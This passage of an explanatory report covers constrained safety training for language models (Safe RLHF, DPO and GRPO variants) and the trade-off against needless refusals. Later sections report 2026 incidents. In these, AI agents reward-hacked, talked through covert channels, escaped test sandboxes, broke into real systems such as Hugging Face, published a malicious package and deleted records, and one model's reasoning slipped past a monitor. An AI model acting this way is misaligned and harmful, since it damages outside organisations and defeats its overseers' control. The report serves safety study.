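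During reinforcement learning, only the last token of a reply receives the reward and the cost. Dai and colleagues alternate between updating the language model and updating the Lagrange multiplier λ, which they adjust using a moving average of recent costs. They split the penalty for moving away from the original model equally between the reward and the cost, then divide the combined update by 1 + λ, so the penalty stays equally strong as λ changes.

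*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that also accept images. Its multiplier follows the rule

ln λ ← ln λ + αλJ_c

where α is a step size and J_c is the average cost measured from the limit. Because the rule changes the logarithm, λ can never reach zero, but it rises slowly from a low value. With α = 0.1 and J_c = 0.5, it takes about 20 updates to go from 1 to 10 and about 180 to go from 0.1 to 1. A model that has stayed well within its limit for a long time and then discovers a harmful way to earn reward could therefore exceed the limit for many updates, as the four-legged robot did when it learned to run.

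In an early test, *BeaverTails* applied this kind of training to Alpaca-7B, a small language model. A learned cost model then rated its replies to *red-team prompts*, which people write to provoke harmful replies, as less harmful than before. This is weak evidence about any harm that the cost model fails to recognise.

### Later constrained methods

Some successors replace the limit on average cost with a stricter one. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF (2025) as requiring high confidence that the model is safe, and RAD (2026) as constraining the whole distribution of costs. Suppose 1,000 test replies have an average cost of −0.05 with a standard deviation of 1. The average is below a limit of zero, but the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is just above it, so a developer who requires 95% confidence would need more replies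 or a safer model.

Other methods simplify the training. Safe RLHF needs a reward model, a cost model and the language model itself. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of replies, making the preferred one more likely. SafeDPO (2025) adapts DPO to safety. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that earlier DPO methods for safety learn about costs inefficiently. Its method keeps the multiplier but trains only two models, one for reward alone and one for reward and cost together. The paper proves bounds on the lost reward and on the violation of the constraint.

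*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty, which cannot oscillate as a multiplier can. A fixed penalty can enforce a budget if it is large enough and applies only to the excess over that budget. For the delivery robot, any such penalty above 210.5 makes the best mixture of routes the only optimal policy, because the robot gains by using the budget and loses by exceeding it. No fixed penalty on every fall had this effect.

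*Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) brings the multiplier to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several replies to the same prompt. The resulting method, Safety-GRPO, aims for the distribution of answers that is closest to the model's own but meets the limits. The target probability of an answer z is proportional to

ν(z) × exp(−λc(z))

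where ν(z) is the model's current probability of giving it. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are harmful and have a cost of 1, the rest have a cost of 0, and the limit is 1%. A multiplier of 2.4 brings the harmful share down to 1%, because exp(−2.4) is about 0.09. The harmless answers keep their relative frequencies, so this step makes the model safer without making it any more helpful. The paper reports that a small model's accuracy rose from 75.1% to 80.4%, but with a variant that rewards coherent answers, so this is not evidence about safety.

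*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes LARA, a method that leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts the balance between reward and cost while the model generates its reply. A developer could change the balance without retraining the model, but anyone with a copy of the model could run it without the adjustment.

These methods enforce limits in different ways, but errors in measuring harm affect all of them. A cost model that scores single replies may miss harm that builds up over hundreds of tool calls that each look harmless.

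### Adversarial prompts and needless refusals

The limit in Safe RLHF applies to an average over prompts, so the choice of prompts matters as much as the share of wet floors did for the robot. Harmful requests are rare in ordinary use, so developers include more of them in training and testing by using red-team prompts, some written by people and others by language models.

A model can do well on such prompts by refusing too much. Suppose one message in 1,000 asks for something harmful, and the model complies with 20% of these requests and refuses 1% of harmless messages. After training on adversarial prompts, it complies with 2% of harmful requests and refuses 3% of harmless ones. The table shows the effect of these rates in a test where half the prompts are harmful, and in ordinary use.

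| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies, 1,000 test prompts | 100 | 10 |
| Needless refusals, 1,000 test prompts | 5 | 15 |
| Harmful replies, 1 million ordinary messages | 200 | 20 |
| Needless refusals, 1 million ordinary messages | 9,990 | 29,970 |

In the test, the training prevents nine harmful replies for every needless refusal it adds. In ordinary use, it adds 111 needless refusals for every harmful reply it prevents. This may be a good trade if the harmful replies explain how to make a weapon and a bad one if they are rude jokes. To decide, the developer must measure both rates separately and weight them by the mix of messages in ordinary use.

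Training on extra adversarial prompts need not make a model overcautious if the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, just as a robot with a water sensor could keep using the lobby on dry days. Overcaution is harder to avoid when a prompt looks the same whoever sends it. Suppose people ask which medicines are dangerous together. An answer is worth 1 if the sender is honest and −100 if the sender means harm, and a refusal is worth 0. If one sender in 1,000 means harm, answering is worth about 0.9 on average, so the model should answer. If half the senders in training mean harm, answering is worth −49.5 on average, and the model learns to refuse. Refusing becomes the better choice once about 1% of senders mean harm.

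To limit this effect, the developer can add harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Like near misses in driving, these prompts show the model which details separate a harmful case from a harmless one.

### Hazardous tasks for agents

For an agent with tools, the hazard is often a task it cannot complete honestly, such as one that requires a missing file, or a grading program that is easy to fool. An agent that earns reward by exploiting such a flaw is *reward hacking*.

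Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied the effect by creating the danger on purpose. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how researchers trained a large model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. They then tested it on simulated security tasks in which a second language model made up the result of every tool call, so no command reached a real system.

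The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models. The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that rewarding cheating can lead to more serious misconduct.

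Flawed tasks can also enter ordinary training by accident. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in over 10% of the environments. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to make stopping a better choice for a model, using graders that reward it for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, and cheating on an impossible task succeeds 5% of the time. If stopping earns 0, the agent learns to cheat. If stopping and correctly reporting the fault earns 0.5, that is the better choice unless cheating works more than half the time. However, the grader has to identify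 broken tasks correctly, or the agent will learn to give up on hard ones.

### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws in software. It switched off some of its products' safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran them in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents reached the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to their test tasks. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the break-in the next day.

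No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another through channels they were not supposed to have. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved before. Agents were also more likely to join these discussions if OpenAI let them reason for longer.

Earlier training probably contributed. OpenAI found that during one of the training runs behind the main model, agents probed forbidden parts of their environment increasingly often, and some earned reward by doing so. People also missed warnings. One team saw an agent gain forbidden internet access in late May, and in June the staff who responded to an alert advised that the test did not need to stop.

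OpenAI's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, were not running on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitors using lessons from the incident, so they may do less well on an unfamiliar incident.

Anthropic reported three incidents of its own on 30 July and later found a fourth. All of them happened in security tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic's later assessment of the incidents gives the details:

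- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched that of its fictional target, and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

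Anthropic at first described these cases as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation after replaying parts of the Mythos 5 run with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection.

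The case also showed a weakness in learned judges of harm. One of Anthropic's newer monitors missed the attack when it was later tested on the Mythos 5 transcript, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

Such failures can be too rare for a small test to show. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found six runs involved in the first three incidents, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs would most likely have contained none. The rate may be much higher among runs with an open connection, because some runs in the search may not have had one. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. They acted only after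 stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so nobody knows how well these figures predict their behaviour on real systems.

Both companies had deliberately created dangerous conditions. This is a sensible way to learn about rare failures, but oversampling such conditions is harmless only if the consequences stay inside the test, and here they did not. If the delivery robot's tester wets the floor of a real lobby full of visitors, each extra fall could hurt someone, and correcting the estimated fall rate with importance weights would not reduce that harm.

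Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. That is a strong argument for better isolation, but not for relying on it alone. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 in a separate test, where isolation could not have helped because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

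### What stopped and what has resumed

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the July attack. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August, some research was slowly resuming under new controls, but the company's largest planned training run was still on hold.

A second pause followed in September. OpenAI announced it hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) instead attributes the pause to a research model that had gained limited internet access that month. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause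 over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that training resumed on 1 October.

| Activity | Interruption | Latest reported state |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, reinforcement learning on models intended for release | After the July incident | Some research resuming by 26 August |
| OpenAI, reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days in September | Resumed on 1 October |
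| Anthropic, security tests of unreleased models | After the July incidents | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic, higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Most training resumed by 31 August, with some environments still paused |
| Anthropic, initial training of new frontier models | Six-week delay | Reported in December |

The six-week delay appears in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article that draws on TechCrunch's reporting. Anthropic said it made this decision independently of any safety incidents.

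The conditions for training have changed more than the table shows. On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI treats this as a long-term aim and admits that such arguments are hard to make rigorous for AI models.

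According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, under the guidelines developers should avoid rewarding cheating, store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, and use monitors that can pause a run automatically. Graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because rewarding or penalising it could teach the model to hide misconduct. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment.

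By 18 November 2026, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI considered it responsible to train frontier models only if they had no live internet access. This restriction makes training less realistic, because an agent that will later work on the internet has to practise on a copy of it.

Before the October restart, OpenAI also had teams of agents try to escape from the new training environment. The agents found unknown flaws that let them leave their sandboxes and reach the live internet, and the company says it fixed them before training resumed. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses in a separate review, and had not verified OpenAI's repairs when they reported in October. Escape tests also need containment, because testers are creating a dangerous situation on purpose. Anthropic asks its partners to run such tests under close human supervision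 and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox, and to instruct the model to stop and report if it gets out.
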